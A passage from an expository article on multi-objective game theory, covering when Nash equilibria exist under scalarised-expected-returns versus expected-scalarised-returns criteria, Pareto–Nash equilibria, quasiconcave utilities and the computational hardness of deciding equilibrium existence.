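Nash's proof fails here because it requires every blend of best responses to be a best response too. Under SER, player 1's utility is 8 + 2(x + y − 2)². For any fixed y, this curves upwards in x, so it is highest at x = 0 or x = 2. Player 1's only best response is L when y is below 1 and R when y is above 1. At y = 1, L and R are both best responses, but no blend of them is.

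Player 2's best response, by contrast, changes smoothly with x and is always y = 2 − x. So y = 1 is a best response only to x = 1, which lies in the middle of the gap that player 1 skips. Under ESR, mixtures of L and R fill the gap because they are worth as much to player 1 as either action alone.

Hiding its next action doesn't help player 1 either. In matching pennies, a fair coin protects Even because Odd can't tell which side will come up. But in the (Im)balancing act game under SER, player 2 can restore the average to (2, 2) knowing only how often player 1 uses each action.

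This game has no equilibrium because Player 1 prefers extremes, which is why results that guarantee an equilibrium under SER restrict the shape of utility functions. Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on the payoffs. With the same two utility functions, another three-action game from the article by Rădulescu and colleagues has an equilibrium, in which both players always play M and receive (3, 2).

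### What the missing equilibrium means

An equilibrium can serve as a forecast that holds even when the players know it. If an analyst announces equilibrium probabilities for each player's actions, players who believe the forecast have no reason to deviate from it. In the (Im)balancing act game under ESR, the analyst could announce that player 1 will mix L and R evenly and that player 2 will play M. Under SER, the same announcement would lead player 1 to abandon the mixture, and any other forecast of fixed strategies would also give at least one player a reason to deviate.

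Each player still has a best response to any fixed strategy of the other and can secure a minimum utility. Player 2 can guarantee 3 by always playing M, because player 1 can then move the average no further from balance than (3, 1) or (1, 3). Player 1 can guarantee at most 8, the utility it gets from the balanced vector, because player 2 can always restore balance.

An analyst can also predict the result if one player has to commit to a strategy first and the other observes it:

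- If player 1 commits first, player 2 restores the balance and the utilities are 8 and 4.
- If player 2 commits first, its best choice is M. Player 1 answers with L or R, and the utilities are 10 and 3.

Each player therefore does better by moving second. In matching pennies, the order does not affect the expected payoffs if the first player can commit to a fair coin toss without revealing the result. When both players of the (Im)balancing act game choose at once, no pair of strategies makes each a best response to the other.

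If players fix their schedules in advance and value the average of a finite block, the game is finite and so has an equilibrium under ESR, however long the block is. This is compatible with the missing equilibrium under SER, the limit of valuing longer and longer blocks, because players in the block game can randomise over entire schedules. For example, player 1 can toss one coin to decide whether to play L throughout or R throughout, while player 2, who can't see the coin, plays M throughout. Every block then averages (3, 1) or (1, 3), and neither player can gain by switching to another schedule. A player who draws a new action at every play can't reproduce this, because its average drifts towards the middle.

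## Third view: assume no utility function and rule out dominated responses

ESR and SER both need a utility function for each player, and sometimes nobody can supply one. Fred Rigby, an operations researcher, met this problem when his group analysed a combat situation in which one side tried to move its forces and the other tried to stop it. Each pair of strategies led to some delay and some losses, and how much each mattered depended on a battle still to come. Shapley and Rigby (1959) recount in *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs* that the group tried to estimate an exchange ratio between delay and losses but failed completely, so it solved the game for several arbitrary ratios, which Rigby thought unsatisfactory.

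In *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, Shapley (1956) left the exchange ratio between objectives unspecified. A player then has a clear reason to deviate only if the new payoff vector is better at every ratio, meaning it improves at least one objective and worsens none.

### Dominated responses

A vector v Pareto dominates a vector w if v is at least as large on every objective and larger on at least one. For example, (3, 2) dominates (3, 1), but neither of (3, 1) and (1, 3) dominates the other. Write Vᵢ(s) for player *i*'s expected payoff vector when the players use the strategies s, and s₋ᵢ for everyone's strategies except player *i*'s. Then s is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium if no player *i* has a strategy sᵢ′ for which

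Vᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) Pareto dominates Vᵢ(s).

In a weak Pareto–Nash equilibrium, no player can improve all its objectives at once by changing only its own strategy. Every Pareto–Nash equilibrium is also a weak one, but not every weak one is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium. Suppose a player can choose between payoffs of (0, 0) and (1, 0) and takes (0, 0). This choice meets the weak condition because switching would not improve the second objective, but it fails the Pareto–Nash condition because (1, 0) dominates (0, 0).

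Suppose the two commuters from the first example can also take a bus that costs 6 and takes 35 units of time. The train costs 5 and takes 30, so it dominates the bus whatever the other commuter does, and no Pareto–Nash equilibrium gives the bus any probability. An analyst can rule out the bus knowing only that both commuters would rather spend less money and less time.

Because the definition compares expected vectors, it relies on Shapley's assumption that players regard a lottery over vectors as equivalent to its average. SER makes the same assumption, but a player who follows ESR would reject it.

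### Players who cannot rank every pair of outcomes

The analyst may lack the exchange ratio, as Rigby did, but the player may lack it too. *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* gives the example of a firm that wants both profits and sales. The firm may be unable to rank two outcomes when one has higher profits and the other higher sales. Its preferences then violate completeness, the first of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the theorem behind ESR does not apply to it.

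*Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* (Roemer, 2005) interprets each player as an organisation and relates Shapley's equilibrium to one in which factions inside each organisation bargain. If each faction cares about one objective and can veto any change that hurts it, the organisation will deviate only to a payoff vector that dominates its current one.

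In 1956, David Blackwell took a different approach to vector payoffs. In an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can stop them from exceeding. Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* replaced this single number with a set of vectors. Katz explains in *Infinitely Repeatable Games* that the question is whether one player can force the average payoff of a repeated game to approach a chosen set.

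In the (Im)balancing act game, player 2 can force the average towards the single vector (2, 2). It subtracts 2 from the second objective's payoff on each play and keeps a running total of the differences. When the total is positive, it plays L, which gives at most 2 on the second objective. When the total is negative, it plays R, which gives at least 2, and when the total is zero, it plays M. The total therefore stays between −1 and 1, so after T plays the average of each objective is within 1/T of 2, whatever player 1 does.

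This guarantee for one player needs no assumption about what the other player wants, whereas an equilibrium depends on the aims of all the players. Most later work on one-shot games with vector payoffs has followed Shapley. According to Rădulescu and colleagues, Borm and co-authors proved in 1990 that Pareto equilibria exist in two-player games with several objectives. In *Axiomatizations of Pareto Equilibria in Multicriteria Games* (1997), Voorneveld, Vermeulen and Borm asked which principles single out Pareto equilibrium. Their main principle, consistency, requires that if some players commit to their equilibrium strategies, the strategies of the rest are still an equilibrium of the smaller game. Two existing axiomatisations of Nash equilibrium extend to vector payoffs immediately, and a third needs an extra axiom.

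### Positive weights find every Pareto–Nash equilibrium

Replacing each player's payoff vectors with weighted sums of their entries produces an ordinary game. Each player has its own weights, which are all positive and add up to 1. A set of strategies is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game for at least one choice of weights.

Every Nash equilibrium of a game with positive weights is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium. If a player could move to a dominating vector, at least one objective would rise and none would fall, so the player's weighted sum would rise, which contradicts the Nash equilibrium. Since every finite weighted game has a Nash equilibrium, every finite multi-objective game has a Pareto–Nash equilibrium.

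The other direction starts from a Pareto–Nash equilibrium and finds the weights. With the other players' strategies fixed, each of player *i*'s actions gives one expected vector, and mixing actions gives any blend of these vectors. The reachable vectors therefore form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. The player's current vector is efficient, meaning that no other point in the polytope dominates it. Every efficient point of a polytope maximizes some weighted sum over the polytope, with strictly positive weights. Under those weights, player *i*'s strategy is a best response. Repeating this for each player gives the weighted game.

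Shapley notes that the flat faces are essential. Suppose a player could reach any vector in a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The point (1, 0) is efficient because every other point in the disc has a smaller first objective. But the player could gain about 0.14 of the second objective by giving up 0.01 of the first, and about 0.014 by giving up 0.0001. The rate of exchange grows without limit near (1, 0), so any positive weight on the second objective makes some move worthwhile. On a polytope the rate has a maximum, so a small enough positive weight makes no move worthwhile. Weak Pareto–Nash equilibria match the games in which some but not all of a player's weights may be zero, and for these a convex shape is enough.

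Shapley's theorem concerned games in which one player wants to raise every component of a vector and the other wants to lower them. Even in these games, each player needs its own weights, so the weighted game may not be zero-sum. For example, if the side moving its forces cares mainly about avoiding delay and the side blocking it cares mainly about inflicting losses, both may prefer an outcome with less delay and more losses. Shapley observed that the theorem extends to games that are not zero-sum, but he thought the case for equilibrium as a solution was weaker in those games.

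*Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (Bade, 2005) generalises the theorem beyond finite games. The equilibria of a game with incomplete preferences are all the equilibria of the games obtained by completing those preferences, that is, by ranking the pairs the players left unranked. Completing them with linear weights is enough when the preferences have a concave vector representation.

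The theorem can fail if players cannot randomise. *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) gives an example in which a player receives (4, 4) in equilibrium and could switch to (3, 6) or (6, 3), neither of which dominates (4, 4). With weight *w* on the first objective and 1 − *w* on the second, (4, 4) is worth 4, (3, 6) is worth 6 − 3*w* and (6, 3) is worth 3 + 3*w*. For (4, 4) to be best, *w* would have to be at least 2/3 and at most 1/3, so (4, 4) maximises no weighted sum.

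Once the player can mix, an equal mixture of the two alternatives averages (4.5, 4.5), which is better than (4, 4) in both objectives, so (4, 4) is no longer an equilibrium. In an ordinary game, by contrast, every equilibrium in pure strategies remains one when mixing is allowed. Cerboni Baiardi and co-authors use nonlinear functions to find equilibria like (4, 4) in games without mixing. One of these functions scores a vector by its smallest gain in any objective relative to the equilibrium vector, so (4, 4) scores 0 and both alternatives score −1.

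### The same theorem in Markov games

A Markov game lasts for several steps, and at each step the players' actions affect both their payoffs and the next state. Lin and colleagues prove that every finite Markov game with vector payoffs and a fixed number of steps has a Pareto–Nash equilibrium. They fix positive weights on the objectives and work backwards from the last step, solving an ordinary one-shot game at every step and state.

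Proving that every equilibrium can be found using weights is harder. A player's expected total is not linear in its action probabilities, because an early action changes how often later states occur. Lin and colleagues therefore describe a strategy by its occupancy measure, which records how often each state and action occur together. The expected total is linear in these frequencies, and finitely many linear constraints determine which frequencies are possible. The vectors a player can achieve therefore form a polytope, as before, and the rest of the proof still holds.

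They also measure how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium. If a deviation would change player *k*'s objectives by d₁, …, d_M, the measure is

max over players and deviations of min(d₁, …, d_M).

This is the largest amount by which any player could improve all its objectives at once. A deviation that gains 3 on one objective and 0.5 on another counts as 0.5. The measure is zero exactly at the weak Pareto–Nash equilibria, and it doesn't distinguish weak equilibria from ordinary ones. In the choice between (0, 0) and (1, 0), it is zero for both.

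The smallest of several gains is never more than a weighted average of them. So if no player can gain more than ε in some weighted game, no player can improve all its objectives by more than ε in the original game. Agents that learn an approximate equilibrium for one set of weights have therefore also found an approximate weak Pareto–Nash equilibrium.

When the weights are known in advance, the number of episodes that Lin and colleagues need to learn such an equilibrium grows at most in proportion to

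H⁴S²A/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of combinations of actions. Halving the permitted error ε multiplies this bound by four.

The bound has the same order when the weights become known only after data collection. The agents first ignore the objectives and explore states and actions for which the learned model's estimates are still uncertain. The algorithm can then compute an equilibrium of the learned game for any weights, without new data. One round of exploration suffices for all weights because neither the payoff vectors nor the rules for moving between states depend on them. If the estimate of every objective is within some error, so is the estimate of every weighted average.

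Lin and colleagues tested the method in four simulated tasks, each with two agents and two objectives. In one, the agents control traffic lights at neighbouring junctions and trade throughput against fairness between queues. The best deviation they could find gained 7.1 on average with their method, compared with 13.7 to 14.2 with four alternatives. In a race for two kinds of resource, it gained 3.1 with their method and 15.5 to 18.9 with the alternatives. All four tasks contained valuable options that undirected exploration rarely finds, and the method's advantage disappeared when those options were easy to reach.

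The guarantees have practical limits. The bound grows with the number of combinations of actions, which is 59,049 for ten players with three actions each. A central learner has to choose everyone's actions during exploration, and the algorithm relies on a separate program to solve each game exactly. The guarantee for preferences revealed later covers only weighted sums. The learned model might still be useful for a player with nonlinear utility, but an equilibrium may not exist under SER.

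### Players with nonlinear utility

Although the theorem uses linear weights, it also limits which equilibria players with nonlinear utility can reach under SER. A utility function is strictly increasing if it rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. If every player has such a function, every Nash equilibrium under SER is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium. If one were not, some player could change its strategy to get an average vector that dominates its current one. That would raise the player's utility under SER, which contradicts the equilibrium.

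Conversely, every Pareto–Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium when each player maximizes some positively weighted sum of its objectives, and such a sum is a strictly increasing utility function. The Pareto–Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the outcomes that are stable under SER for at least one choice of strictly increasing utility functions. The best argument for the concept is that an analyst who knows only that the players value averages and want more of each objective can safely exclude everything outside this set, but has no grounds to exclude anything inside it.

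Without the condition on the utility functions, a player may choose a dominated response. A player whose utility is the smaller of its two objectives is indifferent between (1, 1) and (1, 2), so it may choose (1, 1), which is only a weak equilibrium. With the threshold utility from the first section, which is 1 if the first objective is at least 1, a player may choose (2, 2) when (3, 3) is available, which is not even a weak equilibrium.

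Linear weights also do not always predict a nonlinear player's choice, even when they are consistent with it. Suppose a player chooses alone between (4, 0) and (0, 4), and its utility is the product of the objectives. Under SER, its only optimal strategy is to play each half the time, for an average payoff of (2, 2). Equal weights make that mixture optimal too, but they make every other mixture just as good, and any other weights favour one of the two actions.

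Under ESR, the connection to Pareto–Nash equilibrium fails because a player may prefer a dominated response. If a third action worth (1.9, 1.9) is added to (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the utility is still the product, the third action has an expected utility of 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61 and the other two have 0. An ESR player therefore always takes the third, even though an equal mixture of the first two averages (2, 2), which dominates (1.9, 1.9). This doesn't happen because the product fails to be strictly increasing at (4, 0), where more of the first objective adds nothing. With the strictly increasing function √x + √y, which Lin and colleagues use in a similar example, the player still prefers the third action, which is worth about 2.76, to the other two, which are worth 2 each.

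Lin and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer Pareto–Nash equilibrium to ESR. It is a good reason only if the player cares about averages, since no single play of the mixture yields (2, 2).

### How little the concept rules out

In the (Im)balancing act game, every pair of strategies is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium. The two objectives always sum to 4, so raising one lowers the other and no payoff vector dominates another. The same result follows from weighting the objectives equally, which makes every cell worth 2 and leaves both players indifferent among all their strategies.

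With the players' actual utility functions, by contrast, player 2 plays M in every equilibrium under ESR, and no equilibrium exists under SER. Every finite game has a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, but this does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists under SER with the players' actual utility functions.

The original game between the two commuters has the same problem. Without the bus, the taxi is always faster and the train is always cheaper, so every combination of strategies is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium. Adding objectives usually enlarges the set of equilibria. For weak equilibria, the set never shrinks, because a deviation then has to improve the new objective as well.

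Rigby expected a large set of equilibria and defended it on the grounds that vector payoffs leave open a question the model needs answered, so the analyst should not expect a single clear solution. With K + 1 objectives, each of two players has K free weights, and the equilibria form a family with 2K parameters. Rigby thought this family might still cover only a small part of all possible strategy pairs and could narrow the range of exchange ratios worth arguing about. That is true of some games, but in the (Im)balancing act game there is no narrowing at all.

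In *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (2005), Bade also regarded the number of equilibria as a drawback and hoped for results on refinements, stricter definitions that discard some equilibria. One refinement, Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium, keeps only equilibria that can survive small mistakes by the players. Tijs, Borm and van Megen (1999) prove that perfect equilibria exist in games with several objectives. But they also give an example in which these equilibria differ from the perfect equilibria of the corresponding trade-off games, so an analyst can't always find them by trying different weights.

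### Comparing the solution sets

A designer with a single agent can compute the undominated options first and ask about utility later, because some undominated option is best for any increasing utility function. Mannion and Rădulescu, in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, examined in 2023 whether this works with two players. They designed a small game in which both players receive the same vector:

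| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1: L** | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| **Player 1: R** | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

They computed the game's Pareto front, the set of joint strategies whose average payoff vector no other joint strategy dominates, and compared it with the Nash equilibria under SER. The players' utilities were either weighted sums or Cobb–Douglas functions, which have the form xʷy¹⁻ʷ. They varied both the strategies and the weights in steps of 0.01, checking 10,201 joint strategies for each of 10,201 pairs of weights. With weighted sums, at least one equilibrium was always on the front. With Cobb–Douglas functions, some pairs of weights gave equilibria, but none of those equilibria were on the front.

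Because a grid can miss equilibria, Mannion and Rădulescu left a proof for later work, but a short calculation confirms one case. Let player 1 care only about the first objective, so u₁ = x, and let u₂ = x^0.42 y^0.58. Write *q* for the probability that player 2 plays L. Player 1 averages 1 + 2*q* on the first objective from L and 1 + *q* from R, so it plays L whenever *q* is above 0. In equilibrium *q* cannot be 0, because player 2 would then gain by sometimes playing L, whatever player 1 did. Player 1 therefore always plays L in equilibrium, which makes the average vector (1 + 2*q*, 2 − *q*). Player 2's utility is then highest at *q* = 0.55, so the only equilibrium outcome is (2.1, 1.45). But if player 1 played L with probability 0.8 and player 2 with probability 0.62, the average would be about (2.12, 1.46), which is better on both objectives.

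Mannion and Rădulescu conclude that designers who want stable outcomes should work from utility functions, since a search of the front alone may find no equilibrium. Their result supports the advice against searching only the front, but it does not count against Pareto–Nash equilibrium. Pareto–Nash equilibrium depends only on what each player can achieve by changing alone, and reaching (2.12, 1.46) requires both players to change. The equilibrium at (2.1, 1.45) is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, because player 1 can improve the second objective only by giving up some of the first, and player 2 faces the same trade-off.

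The Pareto–Nash set avoids the error by including almost every pair of strategies. Whenever player 2 mixes L and R, L gives player 1 more of the first objective and R gives it more of the second, so none of player 1's strategies is dominated. Player 2 faces a trade-off whatever player 1 does, so none of its strategies is dominated either. The set leaves out only the pairs in which player 2 always plays L and player 1 sometimes plays R, or player 2 always plays R and player 1 sometimes plays L.

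## Which utility functions guarantee an equilibrium when averages are valued

Under SER, the (Im)balancing act game has no Nash equilibrium because player 1 prefers extremes. Röpke and colleagues proved in 2022 that a finite multi-objective normal-form game has at least one Nash equilibrium if every player follows SER and has a utility function that is continuous and quasiconcave, where quasiconcave means that the player likes compromises.

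### The proof

The proof turns the game into one with infinitely many pure strategies. Suppose a player has two actions and plays the first with probability *p*. In the new game, the player simply picks the number *p* between 0 and 1, and that choice counts as a pure strategy. With more actions, it picks a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Player *i*'s payoff from a combination of choices s is its SER value in the original game,

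gᵢ(s) = uᵢ(Vᵢ(s)),

where Vᵢ(s) is again the expected payoff vector. An equilibrium in pure strategies of the new game is therefore an equilibrium in mixed strategies of the original one, and vice versa.

The Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan theorem, which dates from 1952, says that a game like this has an equilibrium in pure strategies under three conditions:

- Each player's set of strategies is non-empty, convex and compact (closed and bounded). Lists of probabilities form such a set.
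- Each player's payoff varies continuously with everyone's strategies. Vᵢ(s) is a sum of products of probabilities, so it is continuous, and uᵢ is continuous by assumption.
- Each player's payoff is quasiconcave in its own strategy.

The third condition follows from the shape of the utility function. With the other players' strategies fixed, blending two of player *i*'s strategies blends their expected vectors in the same proportions. Quasiconcavity of uᵢ then gives

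gᵢ(λsᵢ + (1 − λ)sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(λVᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + (1 − λ)Vᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ)) ≥ min{gᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ), gᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ)}.

This restores the step of Nash's proof that fails in the (Im)balancing act game. Two best responses give the same utility, so by the inequality any mixture of them gives at least as much and is also a best response. The set of best responses is therefore convex, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies.

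The translation also works in the other direction. In their article on single- and multi-objective games, Röpke and colleagues proved that every game with continuous payoffs and compact, convex strategy sets has an equivalent multi-objective game under SER. In their construction, the payoff vector lists the players' probabilities, and the utility functions turn these into the payoffs of the original game. Known results about pure equilibria in games with infinitely many strategies, including examples of games that have none, therefore also apply under SER.

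### What a taste for balance means

A player with quasiconcave utility never ranks a compromise between two alternatives below both of them. Röpke and colleagues note that economists regard such preferences as well behaved. Their later summary, *A Study of Nash Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2023), adds that other researchers have used quasiconcave functions to represent human preferences.

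Quasiconcavity, like SER, depends only on how a player ranks vectors, so an analyst can check it from a user's ranking of average payoffs.

The smaller of two objectives is a continuous, quasiconcave function, and so is their product when payoffs are not negative. With negative payoffs, the product can stop being quasiconcave, because it equals 4 at both (−2, −2) and (2, 2) but 0 halfway between them. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest setting the utility to 0 whenever an objective is negative, which makes the function quasiconcave everywhere and keeps it continuous. The theorem does not cover the threshold function, because that function is discontinuous.

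Players who like balance can still disagree about the right balance. Suppose player 1's utility in the (Im)balancing act game is xy and player 2's is xy³. The two objectives always sum to 4, so player 1 wants an average of (2, 2) and player 2 wants (1, 3). In the only equilibrium, player 1 always plays L, player 2 always plays R, and the result is (2, 2). Player 2 would like more of the second objective, but none of player 2's actions adds more of it than R does.

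### Players who prefer extremes

The mirror-image condition, convexity, gives no guarantee even in its strict form, in which a blend of two different vectors is always worth strictly less than the same blend of their values. Röpke and colleagues show this with a game in which both players' utility is x² + y²:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | (2, 0); (1, 0) | (1, 0); (0, 2) |
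| **Player 1: B** | (0, 1); (2, 0) | (0, 2); (0, 1) |

When the actions match, player 1's vector is worth 4 and player 2's is worth 1. When they differ, the values are reversed. The trade-off game is therefore matching pennies with payoffs of 4 and 1, and under ESR both players choose each action with probability 1/2 and have an expected payoff of 2.5.

Under SER, mixing lowers utility. If player 2 tosses a fair coin, player 1's average payoff is (1.5, 0) from A and (0, 1.5) from B, each with a utility of 2.25. An even mix of A and B averages (0.75, 0.75), which has a utility of only 1.125. The same utilities apply to player 2 when player 1 tosses a fair coin. At any other odds, one pure action is strictly best, so mixing is never a best response for either player. Since no pair of pure actions is stable either, the game has no equilibrium.

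Two lemmas in the same article explain the pattern. The first is that a player with quasiconvex utility always has a pure best response. This holds because a mixed strategy's expected vector is a weighted average of the vectors from its actions, and a quasiconvex function is never higher at a weighted average than at the best of the vectors being averaged.

By the second lemma, a player with strictly quasiconvex utility mixes only between actions that have the same expected vector. Equal utility isn't enough. For example, the vectors (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) have the same utility, but any mixture of them is worse than either.

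This makes mixed equilibria rare. In an ordinary game, a player is willing to mix two actions if their expected payoffs are equal, which is one equation. With *d* objectives and strictly quasiconvex utility, the two expected payoff vectors must agree on every objective, which is *d* equations. If all players have such utilities, an equilibrium with mixing must satisfy *d* times as many equations as there are free probabilities. With two or more objectives and randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that a solution exists is zero.

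Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, reached a similar conclusion for games with a single payoff. Their players assign a value to the whole probability distribution of that payoff, which need not be its expectation. If this value is strictly convex in a player's own probabilities, the player uses a pure strategy in every equilibrium of almost every game. They add that a large random game has a pure equilibrium with probability about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, so about 37% of such games have no equilibrium. The 37% figure also holds for SER players with strictly quasiconvex utilities if each player's payoff vectors are independent random draws, since only pure equilibria are then possible.

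### Whether a weaker condition would do

A game can lack an equilibrium even if only one player's utility is not quasiconcave. In the next game, player 1 follows SER with utility x² + y², and player 2 gets an ordinary payoff of 1 when the actions differ and 0 when they match.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | (3, 1); 0 | (2.9, 1.1); 1 |
| **Player 1: B** | (1.1, 2.9); 1 | (1, 3); 0 |

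Matching player 2's action gives player 1 a slightly more lopsided vector, worth 10 instead of 9.62. Mixing evenly would lower player 1's utility to about 8, so it never does. Player 2 is willing to mix only if player 1 mixes evenly, so player 2 must play a pure action in any equilibrium. But player 1 would match that action, and player 2 would then want to switch, so no equilibrium exists.

A similar game exists for every continuous utility function that is not quasiconcave. Such a function is lower at some blend of two vectors than at either vector. Moving from that blend towards each vector until utility first reaches some fixed higher level gives two vectors of equal value, with everything between them worth less. In the game, player 1 receives one of these vectors when both players choose A and the other when both choose B. When the actions differ, player 1 receives a vector between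 the two, close to the one its own action would have earned if the actions had matched. If these in-between vectors are close enough to the original two, player 1 strictly prefers to match any pure action and never mixes evenly, so the argument above applies.

For continuous utilities, then, quasiconcavity is the weakest condition on a player's utility that guarantees an equilibrium for every payoff table and against every ordinary opponent. A particular game can still have an equilibrium without it. Rădulescu and colleagues give an example with the utilities of the (Im)balancing act game, x² + y² for player 1 and xy for player 2. Both players receive the vector in the cell:

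| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| **Player 1: M** | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| **Player 1: R** | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

They list three pure equilibria under SER, at (L, L), (M, M) and (R, R). All three survive deviations to other pure actions, but only (M, M) survives deviations to mixed strategies as well. At (L, L), player 2 has a utility of 4 and can raise it to 4.083 by playing M one time in six. At (R, R), it can go from 3 to 3.125 by playing M a quarter of the time. There are equilibria close to both cells, however, and the full list has four entries:

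| Player 1 | Player 2 | Average vector | u₁, u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | M | (3, 2) | 13, 6 |
| L | L 5/6, M 1/6 | (3.5, 1.17) | 13.61, 4.08 |
| R | M 1/4, R 3/4 | (1.25, 2.5) | 7.81, 3.13 |
| L 3/4, M 1/4 | L 2/3, M 1/3 | (3, 1.33) | 10.78, 4 |

In the last equilibrium, player 1 mixes even though it prefers extremes. The second lemma allows this exception. When player 2 plays L two thirds of the time and M one third, player 1's actions L and M both average (3, 4/3), so mixing them does not lower player 1's utility.

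Any further guarantee has to restrict the payoffs as well as the utilities. Röpke and colleagues describe one in their 2023 summary. If all utilities are quasiconvex and the trade-off game belongs to a class that always has a pure equilibrium, the original game also has a pure equilibrium under SER, because no mixture can beat a player's best pure action. Potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from deviating, are one such class. If both players of the (Im)balancing act game had the utility x² + y², both playing L would be an equilibrium, because it gives (4, 0), which is worth 16 to each, and no outcome is worth more.

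### When only some players value averages

Players in the same game may use different criteria, which Röpke and colleagues call a blended setting. The athlete in the shared gym cares about the average over a season, but a neighbour who drops in occasionally may care about each workout. In the 2023 summary's example of a job market, an employer who repeatedly offers jobs on the same terms wants a balanced team on average, while each applicant goes through the process once. A set of strategies is an equilibrium of a blended game if no player can do better under its own criterion by changing only its own strategy.

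The existence proof extends to blended games because ESR players always meet its conditions. An ESR player's expected utility is continuous in everyone's probabilities and linear in the player's own, and a linear function is quasiconcave. A blended game therefore has an equilibrium whenever every SER player has a continuous, quasiconcave utility function. The ESR players can have any utility functions, including discontinuous ones.

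In the gym, the neighbour follows ESR with utility x² + y, where x is cardiovascular health and y is strength. That function is convex, but the theorem still applies because the only SER player is the athlete, whose utility is the product. Depending on what the athlete does, running is worth 17 or 26 to the neighbour and lifting is worth 5 or 4. In equilibrium, the neighbour always runs and the athlete splits the sessions evenly.

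The (Im)balancing act game shows that it matters which player values averages:

| Player 1 (likes extremes) | Player 2 (likes balance) | Example of an equilibrium | u₁, u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | ESR | Player 1 mixes L and R evenly, player 2 plays M | 10, 3 |
| ESR | SER | The same strategies | 10, 4 |
| SER | ESR | None | |
| SER | SER | None | |

In the second row, each play gives (3, 1) or (1, 3), which satisfies player 1, and the average is (2, 2), the best possible result for player 2. The conflict over balance largely disappears because player 1 judges individual plays while player 2 judges the average.

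The third row has no equilibrium. Player 1 never mixes, because its actions always lead to different average vectors and the second lemma therefore rules mixing out. Whatever pure action player 1 chooses, player 2's only best reply leads to (2, 2), and player 1 then prefers to switch actions.

### How hard it is to tell whether an equilibrium exists

If an SER player's utility is not quasiconcave, an analyst has to examine the particular game. The best evidence on how hard this is comes from research on risk. Suppose a player values a random payoff X by its mean minus its variance. The variance is the average of X² minus the square of the average of X, so the player needs only two averages. Treat X and X² as two objectives and write *m* and *s* for their averages. The player's value is then

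m − (s − m²) = m − s + m²,

which is a convex function of the average vector (*m*, *s*). A game between such players is therefore a multi-objective game under SER.

The economist Vincent Crawford showed in 1990 that these games may lack an equilibrium. In his example, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if both choose their first action, *r* if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. If both players subtract the variance from their mean payoff, no equilibrium exists when *r* = 2, for example, but when *r* = 1 there is one in which both mix evenly. Fiat and Papadimitriou prove that an equilibrium exists whenever each player's valuation is concave in that player's own probabilities. This covers players who *add* the variance, because their utility m + s − m² is concave, where m is the mean payoff and s is the mean squared payoff. If an algorithm can also optimise the valuations efficiently,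 finding an equilibrium is no harder, in terms of complexity classes, than finding one in an ordinary game.

They also claimed that deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium is NP-complete for players who subtract the variance. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for a large family of problems for which nobody knows one. It is NP-complete if, in addition, its positive answers are easy to check.

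The payoffs in this construction encode a logical formula. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, strategies that represent that assignment form an equilibrium. If none does, at least one player can gain by abandoning any such strategies. The players can also choose to play a copy of Crawford's game, but that game has no equilibrium. The full game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

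Mavronicolas and Monien (2015), in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations*, report several gaps and errors in the proof, which Fiat and Papadimitriou acknowledged and believed they could repair. Mavronicolas and Monien gave their own proof of strong NP-hardness for two players who minimise their mean cost plus any fixed positive multiple of its variance. They also proved strong NP-hardness for games with many players who have only two strategies each. Strong NP-hardness means that the problem stays hard even without very large numbers in the payoff table. Their main tool, which resembles the second lemma, is that a player mixes only between strategies with the same expected cost.

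As written, the mean–variance utility can fall when an objective improves, which most models of several objectives don't allow. Replacing the objectives for a cost c with Kc − c² and −Kc − c², where K is a constant, avoids this. The players' preferences stay the same because the averages of c and c² can be recovered from the averages of the new objectives. If K is large enough, utility is still convex and now rises with both objectives throughout the game. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists under SER is therefore NP-hard even for convex utilities that always rise when an objective improves.

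If all players have strictly quasiconvex utilities and no coincidental ties in the payoffs allow mixing, only pure equilibria are possible. A computer can then check each cell of the table for profitable switches to other pure actions, which takes little time relative to the table's size. The hard cases are unusual games with many ties, which leave open many possible mixtures.

When utilities are polynomials, such as xy or x² + y², an algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium exists, because the question is whether there are strategies such that, for all deviations, certain polynomial inequalities hold. Algorithms can decide any statement of this form about real numbers, although the known ones become impractical as games grow.

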